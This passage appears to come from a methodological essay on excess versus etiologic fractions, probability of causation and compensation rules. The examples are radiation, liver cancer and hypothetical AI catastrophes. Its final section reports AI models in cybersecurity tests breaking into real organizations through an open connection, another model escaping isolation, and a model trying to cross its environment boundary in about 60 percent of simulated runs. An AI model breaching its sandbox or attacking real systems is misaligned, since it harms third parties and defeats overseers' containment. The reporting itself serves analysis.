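Poole also found a contradiction in the example. By the end of year 8, the woman has supposedly completed a second sufficient cause of liver cancer, but she doesn't develop liver cancer a second time. He argued that at least one of the conditions must therefore have been missing, because a sufficient cause always produces its effect. The soldier example has the same problem, since a shell can kill only a living man and the bullet removed that condition. We can repair the definition by asking whether the person *would have* completed another route by the horizon if the factor had been absent. This gives the same answers in both examples without requiring anyone to suffer the harm twice.

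Poole also objected that nobody in the study dies during its 12 years. Deaths from other causes can change which cases are redundant. If the woman would have died of a heart attack in year 6, she would not have lived to develop cancer in year 8, and her cancer in year 4 would be an excess case.

Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defended their simplifications. They argued that an assumption is legitimate if it could be true, or if dropping it would not change the argument. They added that other researchers often assume no redundancy, even though that assumption can't be true and sometimes changes the conclusion. This general defense doesn't resolve the contradiction about the second cancer, but the repaired definition does.

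Their main reply was that potential outcomes show the mathematical difference between the two fractions but not where it comes from. Sufficient causes show how redundancy arises, why some of it is inevitable, and what makes it more common. For example, redundancy would increase if alcohol, a component of the woman's second route to cancer, became more common in the population. To predict that, we need to know the routes and their components, which we can't learn from her two dates.

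Poole's objection holds for the accelerating version of the etiologic fraction, because we need only the times of a case with and without the factor to decide whether the factor made it happen sooner. The total version requires more than those two times. The town whose faulty gate let the storm water out floods in year 12 with the faulty gate and would have flooded in year 5 with a sound one. These times show that the gate delayed the flood, but not that the water eventually came in through it.

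## Why risk figures do not determine the etiologic fraction

To tell whether a factor made someone's case happen sooner, researchers would need to know when the case would occur with the factor and when it would occur without it, but nobody can observe both dates for the same person. Researchers instead compare a group that has the factor with a similar group that doesn't. Robins and Greenland (1989), in *Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions*, conclude that this comparison is enough to estimate the excess fraction under roughly the conditions that any valid study needs. Estimating the etiologic fraction usually requires very specific further assumptions about how the factor acts, and the data can't confirm them.

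The problem arises even in the simplest situation, where the factor never prevents or delays a case. The accelerating and total versions of the etiologic fraction are then equal (ties aside), so there is only one quantity to estimate.

### What a comparison group reveals

Take a group in which everybody has the factor, with A₀, A₁ and A₂ again standing for the numbers of unaffected, redundant and excess cases. Counting the cases in this group gives

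A₀ + A₁ + A₂ = cases with the factor.

Suppose we also have a perfect comparison group, which shows how many of the same people would have become cases without the factor. That number is

A₀ + A₁ = cases without the factor.

We can't separate A₀ from A₁ using the comparison group, because both kinds of people become cases by the horizon without the factor. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A₂, and therefore the excess fraction. But the etiologic fraction also depends on A₁, and two equations aren't enough to determine all three unknowns.

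Greenland and Robins show how much this matters with the veterans exposed to radiation, of whom 24 developed leukemia within 20 years when 18 would have done so without the radiation. They describe two ways this could have happened. The radiation might have aged everyone by five years with respect to leukemia, so that each case came five years early. Six of the 24 cases occurred in the last five years of the period and would otherwise have occurred after it. The other 18 would still have occurred by year 20, but later than they did. Alternatively, the radiation might have caused mutations that gave leukemia to six veterans who would not otherwise have developed it, and had no effect on the other 18 cases.

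The table adds a third possibility, a mixture of the two.

| What the radiation did | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Excess fraction | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brought every leukemia forward by five years | 0 | 18 | 6 | 25% | 100% |
| Caused six separate leukemias | 18 | 0 | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Caused six separate leukemias and brought nine others forward | 9 | 9 | 6 | 25% | 62.5% |

In all three rows, there would be 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it. A researcher who knows only those totals can't tell which row is correct, although the radiation harmed four times as many of the patients in the first row as in the second.

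The etiologic fraction among people with the factor can be anything from 1 − 1/RR, the excess fraction, up to 1. It is lowest if the factor brought forward none of the cases that would have happened anyway, and highest if it brought forward all of them. This range is 1/RR wide, so the uncertainty is small for very strong causes. With a relative risk of 10, the etiologic fraction is between 90 and 100 percent. With a relative risk of 1, it can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because a factor that doesn't change the number of cases by the horizon may have caused none of them or all of them. This is why Gatto and Campbell warn that redundancy can make a true cause look harmless.

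In the example of 100 futures, 70 catastrophes would have happened without misalignment. That figure alone is consistent with an etiologic fraction for misalignment anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. The etiologic fraction of 80 percent was a separate assumption about how the catastrophes happened.

### A worked range

Suppose a group of people has a 70 percent risk with the factor and would have had a 40 percent risk without it. Of 1,000 such people, 700 become cases, and 400 of them would have become cases without the factor. The 300 excess cases are 43 percent of all cases. The factor may also have made any number of the other 400 cases occur earlier, from none to all, so the etiologic fraction lies between 43 and 100 percent.

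We can narrow this range if the routes to the harm that include the factor are independent of those that don't, meaning that completing one kind doesn't change the chance of completing the other. Of the 600 people who would have stayed well without the factor, 300 become cases with it, so the routes that include the factor are complete in half of the 600. Because of independence, those routes must also be complete in half of the 400 people who would have become cases anyway.

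So 300 people complete only a route with the factor, 200 complete only a route without it, and 200 complete both kinds. If the factor's route always came first in the 200 people who complete both, the factor caused 500 of the 700 cases, or 71 percent. If it never came first, the factor caused 300, or 43 percent. In symbols, independence gives

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ ≤ etiologic fraction ≤ (R₁ − R₀) / [R₁(1 − R₀)].

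The riverside towns' two routes are also independent, and the formula gives the 68 and 81 percent that we found earlier by counting towns.

To get a single value, we also need to know how often the factor's route comes first. If each kind of route is completed at a constant rate over the period, the factor's routes must have a somewhat higher rate to reach half of the people while the others reach 40 percent. The factor then causes 58 percent of the cases.

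| Assumption about the routes | Etiologic fraction, for risks of 70% and 40% |
|---|---|
| The factor never prevents or delays a case | 43% to 100% |
| Also, the two kinds of route are independent | 43% to 71% |
| Also, each kind is completed at a constant rate | 58% |
| Nobody completes both kinds | 43% |
| The factor brings every case forward | 100% |

The two risks are compatible with every row, so they can't tell us which assumption is right.

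Redundancy is negligible for rare harms if the routes to the harm are independent, because few people would complete two of them. With risks of 2 percent and 1 percent, the etiologic fraction then lies between 50 and 50.5 percent. Without independence, the same risks allow anything from 50 to 100 percent. If radiation speeds up a process that was already leading to leukemia, the people whose disease it causes are mostly those who would have developed it anyway, even if they are few. Columbia Public Health cautions that excess fractions are smaller than etiologic fractions even for rare diseases.

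### Larger samples, randomization and the never-preventive assumption

A larger study would not show which account is right, because these examples have no sampling error to reduce. If 24,000 veterans had developed leukemia instead of 24, and 18,000 would have done so without the radiation, both accounts of how the radiation acted would fit the figures as well as before.

Randomization makes the comparison group a reliable guide to what would have happened to the other group without the factor, so we can trust the figure of 18. It doesn't determine the etiologic fraction, because the argument above holds even when that figure is exact. Adjusting for age, smoking and other differences between groups serves the same purpose and has the same limit. Greenland and Robins advise against expecting even a well-adjusted estimate to be a valid estimate of the etiologic fraction.

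The never-preventive assumption doesn't determine the etiologic fraction either. The radiation prevents no leukemia in any of the accounts, so they all satisfy the assumption. It fixes the excess fraction by ruling out people whom the factor protects, but it doesn't limit how many people became cases early. Even the stronger assumption that the factor never delays a case allows the full range of etiologic fractions.

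Some papers that appear to contradict this result use "probability of causation" to mean the probability of necessity, which corresponds to the excess fraction. *Mediated probabilities of causation*, for example, shows that data can identify this probability if the groups are comparable and the exposure never prevents the outcome. It defines the probability by whether a person who has the outcome with the exposure would have avoided it without the exposure, so a veteran whose leukemia came five years early, but who would still have had it by the horizon, doesn't count. The limits derived by Tian and Pearl also apply to the probability of necessity, so they can narrow to a single value while the etiologic fraction remains unknown.

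### What the dates of cases can add

The etiologic fraction concerns when cases happen, so knowing their dates helps. However, separate lists of dates for exposed and unexposed groups do not show when each person would become a case both with and without the exposure.

Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, explains the difference by imagining ideal twins, one with the exposure and one without, each of whom shows exactly what would have happened to the other. Suppose there are two such pairs. The exposed twins fall ill in years 10 and 20, and the unexposed twins in years 20 and 30. There are two ways to pair them:

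- The person who fell ill in year 10 is the twin of the one who fell ill in year 20, and the person who fell ill in year 20 is the twin of the one who fell ill in year 30. The exposure brought both illnesses forward by ten years, so the etiologic fraction is 100 percent.
- The person who fell ill in year 10 is the twin of the one who fell ill in year 30. In the other pair, both twins fell ill in year 20. The exposure brought one illness forward by 20 years and didn't affect the other, so the etiologic fraction is 50 percent.

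Over a 25-year horizon, the excess fraction is 50 percent with either pairing. A real study, even a randomized one, shows the four dates but not how they pair up, because its comparison group resembles the exposed group only as a whole, not member by member.

Still, according to Robins and Greenland, comparing how long people in the two groups stay free of the disease yields simple lower and upper bounds on the etiologic fraction. If, by some date before the horizon, more people have become cases with the factor than would have without it, the factor must have brought forward at least as many cases as the difference. Dividing the largest such difference by the number of cases at the horizon gives a lower bound.

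Greenland and Robins specify only that the veterans had no cases in the first five years and six in the last five. If the other 18 cases were split evenly between the two middle periods, and every leukemia came five years early, a perfect comparison group would show the following pattern.

| Years since the test | New cases with the radiation | New cases without it | Gap in total cases by the end of the period |
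|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10–15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 15–20 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

By year 10, nine veterans have leukemia who would not yet have had it without the radiation. At least nine of the 24 cases are therefore etiologic, which raises the lower bound from 25 to 37.5 percent. Given these dates, the radiation cannot have caused six separate leukemias and done nothing else. The true value may still be below 100 percent, because 15 of the veterans might have fallen ill when they did even without the radiation.

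The etiologic fraction has an upper bound below 100 percent if the factor never delays a case and some cases occur before the two groups' records first diverge. Those cases would have happened at the same time without the factor. For example, if 3 of 24 cases occurred before the records diverged, the factor caused at most the other 21, or 87.5 percent.

### Perfect survival records and the halved lifetime

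Even complete records for an unlimited number of people can leave a wide range of possible etiologic fractions. In Greenland and Robins's example of an exposure that halves everyone's remaining lifetime, the exposure hastens every death, so the etiologic fraction is 100 percent. Suppose that without the exposure people would die at a constant rate and live another 40 years on average, so that with it they live another 20. By year 40, 86 percent of the exposed have died, and the excess fraction is 27 percent, as calculated earlier. Comparing death rates instead gives 50 percent.

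The gap between the groups is largest at about year 28, when 75 percent have died with the exposure and 50 percent would have died without it. The exposure has therefore brought forward the deaths of at least 25 percent of the group, who make up 29 percent of those dead by year 40. Perfect survival records raise the lower bound on the etiologic fraction only from 27 to 29 percent, and the upper bound stays at 100 percent.

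The exposure would produce the same records if, instead of shortening everybody's life, it added a new danger, independent of the existing ones and as deadly as all of them together. The death rate would again double, but each death would be equally likely to come from the new danger or from an old one, so the etiologic fraction would be 50 percent. No comparison of the two groups' survival could show which mechanism was at work.

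### Rates

The 50 percent from the death rates is an *incidence-density fraction*, which is the rate of new cases with the factor minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. It equals the etiologic fraction under the new-danger mechanism but is half of it under the halved-lifetime mechanism. When the routes that involve the factor are independent of the routes that don't, the rates for the two kinds of route add up to the rate with the factor, and the incidence-density fraction is the factor's share of the cases appearing at that moment. In the worked range, the constant rates gave 58 percent in the same way.

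Without such a mechanism, the incidence-density fraction can be badly misleading. In the last five years of the veterans' follow-up, six new leukemia cases appeared with the radiation and nine without it. If leukemia is rare enough that the number of healthy people is about the same in both groups, the incidence-density fraction for that period is (6 − 9)/6, or minus 50 percent. Yet the radiation caused all six cases. The rate was lower only because the radiation had moved many of that period's cases to earlier years.

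Greenland and Robins note that this fraction can be smaller than both of the others, larger than both or between them. They find it useful under some biological models, where it equals the etiologic fraction or is a better lower bound on it than the excess fraction is. But a researcher has to justify the model before using the fraction this way. Morfeld adds that more elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. Even Cox regression, a standard method for comparing rates as they change over time, captures only part of the effect of making a disease occur earlier.

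Gatto and Campbell's study of liver cancer shows the same failure on a small scale. They imagine 100 people with a gene deletion and 100 counterparts who are identical except for the gene. After 12 years, five of the people with the deletion have cancer, compared with three of their counterparts. The five cases were as follows:

- Two would have stayed free of cancer for the whole 12 years without the deletion.
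- One developed cancer because of the deletion but would otherwise have developed it later in the 12 years.
- Two developed cancer by a route that didn't involve the deletion.

The excess fraction is 2/5, or 40 percent, and the etiologic fraction is 3/5, or 60 percent. If the researcher tests everyone each year, she can use rates instead of risks. The people with the deletion spend 1,167 person-years before they develop cancer or follow-up ends, and their counterparts spend 1,187. The ratio of rates is 1.7, the same to one decimal place as the ratio of risks. The incidence-density fraction is 41 percent, so recording the year of each cancer hardly changes the estimate.

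If one of the two excess cases had also been redundant, four of the counterparts would have developed cancer instead of three. The excess fraction would have dropped to 20 percent, and the etiologic fraction would have stayed at 60 percent.

In this imaginary study, the researcher could find the third etiologic case by comparing each person with their own counterpart at the moment of diagnosis. According to Gatto and Campbell, a researcher in a real study would have to match people on every other cause of the disease, known and unknown, and on when they acquired each one, then remove each counterpart from the comparison once the matched person fell ill. Ordinary matching, which is meant to make two groups comparable on average, falls far short of these requirements.

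### Bounds on particular routes

The same asymmetry between the two fractions appears for one sufficient cause instead of one factor, such as a route to lung cancer that needs both asbestos and tobacco smoke. VanderWeele (2010), in *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions*, distinguishes the share of disease due to such a route (the etiologic fraction) from the share that would disappear if the route were removed (the excess fraction). Assuming that the factors never prevent the disease, he obtains exact formulas for the excess fraction but can give only lower bounds for the etiologic fraction. Without that assumption, he can give only lower bounds for both.

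Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, explains the problem by counting unknowns. With two factors, each present or absent, a study can measure four risks. But there can be nine kinds of sufficient cause, because for each factor, a cause may require its presence, require its absence, or not involve it. If neither factor ever prevents the disease, the nine kinds reduce to four, and Lee describes the model as identifiable. But the etiologic fraction also depends on how often one person completes two sufficient causes and which comes first, and a single number for each kind doesn't include either. In the worked range, with only two kinds of sufficient cause and two known risks, the fraction could still be anything from 43 to 100 percent.

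Lee's results from real data show that such bounds may be too wide to be informative. In a study of high blood pressure, the risk was 27 percent among people who were both overweight and aged 40 or older, 15 percent among older people who weren't overweight, and 11 percent among younger people who were overweight. Lee estimated the number of people who completed a route that needs both excess weight and older age, as a percentage of the cases among people with both. The estimate lay between 15 and 100 percent, and after allowing for sampling error, the lower bound was compatible with zero. His figures aren't quite etiologic fractions, because they also include people who completed the joint route after another route had already made them ill.

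### When the two fractions are equal

If the factor never prevents a case, the etiologic and excess fractions are equal exactly when there are no redundant cases (A₁ = 0). The clearest example is a *necessary cause*, meaning the harm can't happen without it, like the contaminated food in the outbreaks mentioned earlier. More generally, if nobody in a perfect comparison group becomes a case by the horizon, the risk figures determine the etiologic fraction, because there are no expected cases to divide between the two types.

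An early horizon can also bring the excess fraction closer to the etiologic fraction. In the invented timetable for the veterans, nobody would have had leukemia by year 10 without the radiation, so the excess fraction is then 100 percent, the same as the etiologic fraction. The excess fraction falls to 50 percent by year 15 and 25 percent by year 20, although the radiation caused every case. However, an early comparison covers only the early cases.

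The fractions are also equal if the routes exclude each other, meaning that nobody who completes the factor's route could have completed another by the horizon. But researchers can't establish this by comparing risks, because the comparison doesn't reveal redundant cases. Gatto and Campbell argue that some people will complete two routes by chance, so exact equality is unlikely for most harms with several causes. Approximate equality is more plausible, particularly for rare harms with independent routes.

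Lee's phrase "no redundancy" is likely to confuse anyone looking for this condition. He assumes only that no two routes are completed at the same instant, so a second route could still be completed a month or ten years later. A population could satisfy his assumption and still have an etiologic fraction of 100 percent and an excess fraction of 25 percent, as the veterans do if the radiation brought every leukemia forward by five years.

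### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Different mechanisms can produce the same risk figures but different etiologic fractions, so evidence about the mechanism can narrow the range of possible fractions. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about legal cases. Statistical data generally place the probability of causation between two limits, and information about how the cause produces its effect can narrow them.

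Suppose that radiation could cause leukemia only by damaging a particular chromosome, and that doctors found no such damage in 6 of the 24 veterans. The radiation can't have caused those six cases, so the upper limit on the etiologic fraction falls from 100 to 75 percent. The lower limit stays at 25 percent, because something else may have damaged the chromosome in some of the other 18. If only the radiation could cause that damage, and the damage always caused the leukemia in people who had it, the radiation would have caused all 18 cases and the fraction would be exactly 75 percent.

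Greenland and Robins regard rabies as a rare case of such decisive knowledge, because doctors knew that the disease killed essentially everyone who developed it. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives a more typical example, a workplace allergen that may cause asthma. Without strong biological assumptions, researchers can't tell whether some of the workers who developed asthma would have developed it later in the study without the allergen. The standard calculation will generally underestimate the share of cases that the allergen helped to cause, by an unknown amount.

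Investigators can sometimes trace individual cases directly to their causes. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* mentions a bullet found in a victim and matched to a particular gun. Even then, the person might have died of heart failure just as the gun was fired, but an autopsy can check for that. Similarly, inspectors who visited the 248 flooded towns with faulty gates could see that the water came through the gate in 188 towns and up through the drains in 60. This would give them the etiologic fraction of 76 percent without any towns for comparison. They would still not know the excess fraction, because they couldn't tell from water marks which of the 188 towns would have flooded through their drains later.

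## Which fraction answers which question: prevention, compensation and timing

Risk figures do not determine the etiologic fraction, and whether that matters depends on what someone wants to know. A health department deciding whether to ban a chemical needs a different number from a court deciding how much compensation to award the people the chemical made ill. Greenland and Robins conclude that no single measure is best for every purpose.

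| Question | Measure | What a perfect comparison group provides |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases would removing the factor avert by the horizon? | Excess fraction, or attributable caseload if the factor also prevents cases | The value |
| How many of the victims did the factor harm? | Etiologic fraction | Usually only a range |
| How much sooner did the harm come? | Expected time lost | The total, but not each victim's share |

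### Prevention

For some harms, all that matters is whether they happen by a certain time. Greenland and Robins give the example of the drug oxytocin, which doctors use to speed up labor, and its effect on deaths during delivery. If a death was going to happen before the end of the delivery anyway, the drug may have hastened or delayed it slightly. That change in timing would interest someone studying how the drug works, but it doesn't count for or against using the drug to prevent such deaths. The relevant measure is the excess fraction, or its counterpart for a protective factor, with the horizon at the end of the delivery.

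The same measure suits most planning, because planners want to know how many cases a factor will add over some period. If the factor also prevents some cases, planners need the attributable caseload, because those cases would occur if the factor were removed.

Both measures assume that somebody can remove the factor without changing anything else. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that a figure for preventable disease means little until its author names an intervention that would do this. Persuading people to eat less and exercise more would affect death rates differently than liposuction would, though both reduce obesity, and the fraction calculated from the death rates of obese and other people need not match either effect. She also warns against using the fractions to rank factors by priority. Any fraction can be made large by defining the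 factor broadly enough. If being over 15 counts as a "risk factor" for breast cancer, its fraction is 100 percent, even though no intervention can remove it.

The major known risk factors for breast cancer have a combined excess fraction of about 25 percent. The other 75 percent includes all the redundant cases, which those factors also helped to cause. Levine notes that some researchers have misread this 75 percent as the share of the disease that is unexplained.

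### Timing

Neither fraction measures how much earlier the factor made the harm happen. Greenland and Robins show why this can matter with two inherited conditions. People with Tay-Sachs disease die in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood. Both conditions cause premature death in nearly everyone who has them, so both have etiologic fractions for death close to 100 percent. But the excess fraction for death by age 20 is near 100 percent for Tay-Sachs and near zero for Huntington's.

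A more direct measure is the *expected time lost*, the average amount by which the factor brings the harm forward. It is also easier to estimate than the etiologic fraction. The total time lost is the sum of everybody's dates of harm without the factor minus the sum of their dates with it. Comparing the exposed people with a perfect comparison group gives both sums, so we don't need to know when each exposed person would have been harmed without the factor. In the example of two pairs of twins, the exposed twins fell ill in years 10 and 20 and the unexposed twins in years 20 and 30. The exposed twins lost (20 + 30) − (10 + 20) = 20 years of health in total, however the twins are paired, although the etiologic fraction depends on the pairing. Morfeld proves the general result for valid studies of factors that never prevent harm. If a factor delays the harm in some people, the subtraction gives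 only the net loss.

Suppose the people in a group would have lived another 40 years on average. An exposure that halves everyone's remaining lifetime shortens their lives by an average of 20 years. An added danger that produces the same survival records kills only half the group. Because the death rate without the danger is constant, the people it kills would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, so the average loss across the whole group is again 20 years. The average loss can therefore be calculated from the survival records without knowing which mechanism was at work.

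People often describe the effects of air pollution as a number of "premature deaths", but that number can't be determined from mortality data. *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and Tuomisto, 2020) concludes that this limitation doesn't affect the economic valuation of cleaner air, although more information about individuals' risks could change it.

The data do not show how to divide the total among the victims. The twin who fell ill in year 10 lost either 10 or 20 years, and the one who fell ill in year 20 lost either 10 years or none. According to Morfeld, researchers can't estimate the years lost by people who die at a particular age, or of a particular disease such as lung cancer, without making untestable assumptions about the mechanism.

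People do not always care most about how much time is lost. Greenland and Robins consider homelessness as a cause of death. Dormitories would prevent deaths from freezing, but some of the people rescued might soon die from the effects of chronic alcoholism, so the gain in years could be slight. They argue that a large etiologic fraction would still be of social concern. In the example of 100 futures, however, the etiologic fraction may give short delays too much weight. Removing misalignment delays 50 catastrophes by a few years and averts 30 altogether, and the fraction counts all 80 equally.

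### Two proposals for radiation victims

If a court counts making an illness occur earlier as harm, it needs the probability of causation, and therefore the etiologic fraction. Greenland and Robins examine two proposals that US Senator Orrin Hatch made in the 1980s for people whose cancer might be due to radiation. Both proposals are meant to work even though nobody can tell which patients the radiation harmed.

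- Under the proportional rule, the court decides what sum would compensate one person whose disease the radiation caused. Every exposed patient then receives that sum multiplied by the attributable fraction.
- Under the threshold rule, a patient receives the full sum if the probability of causation is above 50 percent, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose the full sum is $100,000 and the court applies both rules to the 24 veterans with leukemia, 18 of whom would have had it within 20 years without the radiation. The first three rows of the table assume that the court somehow knows what the radiation did. In the last row, the court knows only the two totals and uses the excess fraction of 25 percent.

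| What the radiation did | Veterans harmed | Payment to each of the 24, proportional rule | Payment to each of the 24, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought every leukemia forward by five years | 24 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Caused six separate leukemias | 6 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Caused six separate leukemias and brought nine others forward | 15 | $62,500 | $100,000 |
| Unknown, so the court uses the excess fraction | 6 to 24 | $25,000 | $0 |

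The payments in the last row are correct if the radiation caused six separate leukemias. If it instead made all 24 leukemias occur five years earlier, every veteran lost five years of healthy life, but they receive either a quarter of what the rule would give them or nothing. Any bias from using the excess fraction is therefore against plaintiffs.

Even with the correct fraction, the threshold rule can pay the wrong total. It pays nothing when there are six victims and 24 full awards when there are 15. With the correct fraction, the proportional rule pays a total equal to one full award per victim, though it spreads the money over harmed and unharmed patients alike.

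A court could reasonably use the excess fraction if it decided that only excess cases deserved compensation, as it might for deaths during delivery. It could also decide to base compensation on time. Neither of Hatch's rules distinguishes a cancer at age 25 from one at age 85, and Greenland and Robins consider paying people in proportion to the years they can expect to have lost. Robins (2004) later presented that choice to legal readers in *Should Compensation Schemes Be Based on the Probability of Causation*. But dividing the money by age runs into the problem Morfeld describes: we can estimate the average loss over everyone exposed, but not the loss of those who fell ill at 25.

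When two parties are responsible, paying by attributable fractions can also give a victim more than the whole loss. Suppose 100 lung cancer patients were exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke. Asbestos but not smoking contributed to 20 of the cancers, smoking but not asbestos to 30, both to 40, and neither to 10. The attributable fractions are 60 percent for asbestos and 70 percent for smoking, so each patient would receive 130 percent of the loss. Greenland and Robins suggest that the court first decide how to divide the cost of the 40 joint cases. If it divides the cost equally, the asbestos company pays 40 percent of each patient's loss and the tobacco company pays 50 percent. Scientific evidence can't determine the division, because each factor is fully a cause of every joint case. Greenland and Robins report that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos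 pay in full, even when the patient smoked.

Since 1990, the US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act has provided one-time payments to people who may have developed cancer or certain other diseases after exposure to weapons tests or uranium work (Congressional Research Service, *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)*, 2019). By 2019, it had awarded more than $2.3 billion to over 35,000 claimants.

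### The rule that the relative risk must exceed two

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that the factor more likely than not caused the disease. The formula 1 − 1/RR gives more than one half exactly when the relative risk is above 2, and many American courts have adopted that threshold as their test. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982). The plaintiffs had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination, and the court held that a relative risk above 2 would meet their burden of proof. The federal judiciary's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* gave the same threshold in 1994, and defense lawyers quickly embraced it, according to Tortini.

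The rule in *Cook*, that a relative risk above two is enough for a plaintiff to win, is sound. The defense turned it into a different and unsound claim, that a plaintiff without a relative risk above two must lose.

If a study is free of confounding and the plaintiff resembles the people in it, a relative risk (RR) above two establishes causation on the balance of probabilities. This is because 1 − 1/RR is a lower limit on the probability of causation, and it exceeds one half when RR is above two. Sun, Shi and Zhao (2024) use this reasoning in *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes*.

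However, a rate ratio above two is not enough. Suppose a factor triples a constant death rate, and researchers follow everybody until they die. The gap between the groups is widest when 80.8 percent have died with the factor and 42.3 percent would have died without it. From the survival records, researchers can therefore conclude only that the factor hastened at least 38.5 percent of the deaths, whereas putting the rate ratio of 3 into the formula gives 67 percent.

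It is a mistake to claim that a relative risk below two defeats the plaintiff, because that treats the lower limit as the answer. In a ruling that Tortini quotes, a court applying the 1995 appeals court decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* reasoned that when the relative risk is 2.0, the alleged cause is responsible for as many cases as all the background causes together. This reasoning assumes that the factor had no part in any case that would have happened without it, which a comparison of risks can't show.

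Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, writes that equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, so common that it has entered judicial precedents and legislation. Some courts have resisted it. Tortini lists a 1999 appeals court decision, in lawsuits over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that rejected a trial court's analysis based on the doubling dose, which is the dose at which the risk is twice what it would be without exposure.

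The confusion also occurs outside the United States. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, report that South Korea has calculated a "probability of causation" in compensation cases since 2005. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* applies the method to a cancer doctor who had worked with radiation. The method's formula is ERR/(1 + ERR), where ERR is the excess relative risk, RR − 1. This equals the excess fraction, (RR − 1)/RR. The assessment of the doctor's case treated a result above 50 percent as showing that radiation was a cause.

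*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, correctly states that a relative risk above two can establish causation on the balance of probabilities, while one below two doesn't by itself show whether causation is more likely than not. In that case, the court has to look at any other evidence.

### How far the defense of the rule goes

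Tortini replies that Greenland's objections might be true in a particular case, but that the party who relies on them has to prove it. If there is serious evidence that a disease appears only after a delay, or only in some people, researchers can study the relevant subgroup, and the rule then applies to that group's relative risk. For diseases that come early, Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) similarly suggests calculating relative risks for separate periods after exposure.

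Treating periods separately helps when a factor's effects are concentrated in one of them, but it doesn't solve the problem of early cases. In the invented timetable for the veterans, the radiation brought every leukemia forward by five years. The nine plaintiffs who fell ill in years 5–10 win, because nobody would have had leukemia by then without the radiation. In the next two five-year periods the relative risk is 1 and then about 0.67, so the other 15 plaintiffs lose, although the radiation caused their leukemias too.

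The argument from the burden of proof is stronger. If the court knows only that the veterans' relative risk over the 20 years is 1.33, the plaintiff has not shown that the probability of causation is above 50 percent, and the court may dismiss the claim for that reason. But this doesn't entitle the court to conclude that the probability is 25 percent, or that the radiation probably didn't cause the disease, because those findings need evidence too. If the law required the defendant to disprove causation, the same figures would decide the case for the plaintiff. The burden of proof also doesn't justify dismissing a claim before hearing evidence about the mechanism, such as chromosome damage that only radiation could have caused, because such evidence can raise the lower limit on the probability of causation.

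The more general defense of excess-based rules is that researchers can estimate the quantity they use. Greenland and Robins accept that this helps explain why attributable fractions are so popular, particularly in case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. But they deny that it is reason enough to neglect other measures. Prevention hardly needs the defense, because planners want to know the excess fraction anyway. For compensation, the defense justifies using the excess fraction as a minimum, so that the 24 veterans are owed at least six full awards between them, but it doesn't justify treating six as the number of people harmed.

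## From many cases to a single catastrophe

A court that hears from 24 veterans has 24 cases to divide, but a single catastrophe provides only one case, or none if it hasn't happened. To define a "share of cases" for a catastrophe, we can replace the group of people with a set of possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A case is then a future in which the catastrophe happens by the horizon, and the share of cases with some feature is the probability of that feature given that the catastrophe happens by then.

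Let P(C) be the probability of a catastrophe by the horizon as things stand, and P(C₀) the probability without the factor. The two fractions become

etiologic fraction = P(the factor helps to cause the catastrophe, given C)

excess fraction = [P(C) − P(C₀)] / P(C).

The second formula, the proportional fall in probability from removing the factor, again relies on the never-preventive assumption.

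The 100 futures in the earlier example were equally likely, so we could calculate both fractions by counting. Suppose instead that each of the 50 redundant futures, in which misuse would have followed anyway, were twice as likely as each of the others. Misalignment's etiologic fraction would rise from 80 to 87 percent (130/150), and its excess fraction would fall from 30 to 20 percent (30/150). There is no long series of catastrophes from which to estimate such weights, so in practice people have to judge them, and two people who agree on the overall probability can disagree about both fractions.

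For a past event, the etiologic question is whether the factor helped to cause it. The answer is yes or no, and good records may show which. The excess question is about what would have happened without the factor, so the answer is usually a probability, Pearl's probability of necessity.

### A breach with surviving records

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and they attacked real systems that they found through it. The three incidents occurred across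 six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

The transcripts clearly show that the misconfiguration contributed to the incidents, since every attack went through the open connection. In a reassessment published in September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is about as certain as a claim about what would have happened otherwise can be, because the models could not have reached the companies' systems without a connection.

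It still falls a little short of certainty. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. When Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos 5 simulated tasks that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its environment, the model tried to cross in about 60 percent of runs. A sealed environment might therefore have delayed a breach instead of preventing it, though nothing in the records suggests that the models in these incidents would have found another way out.

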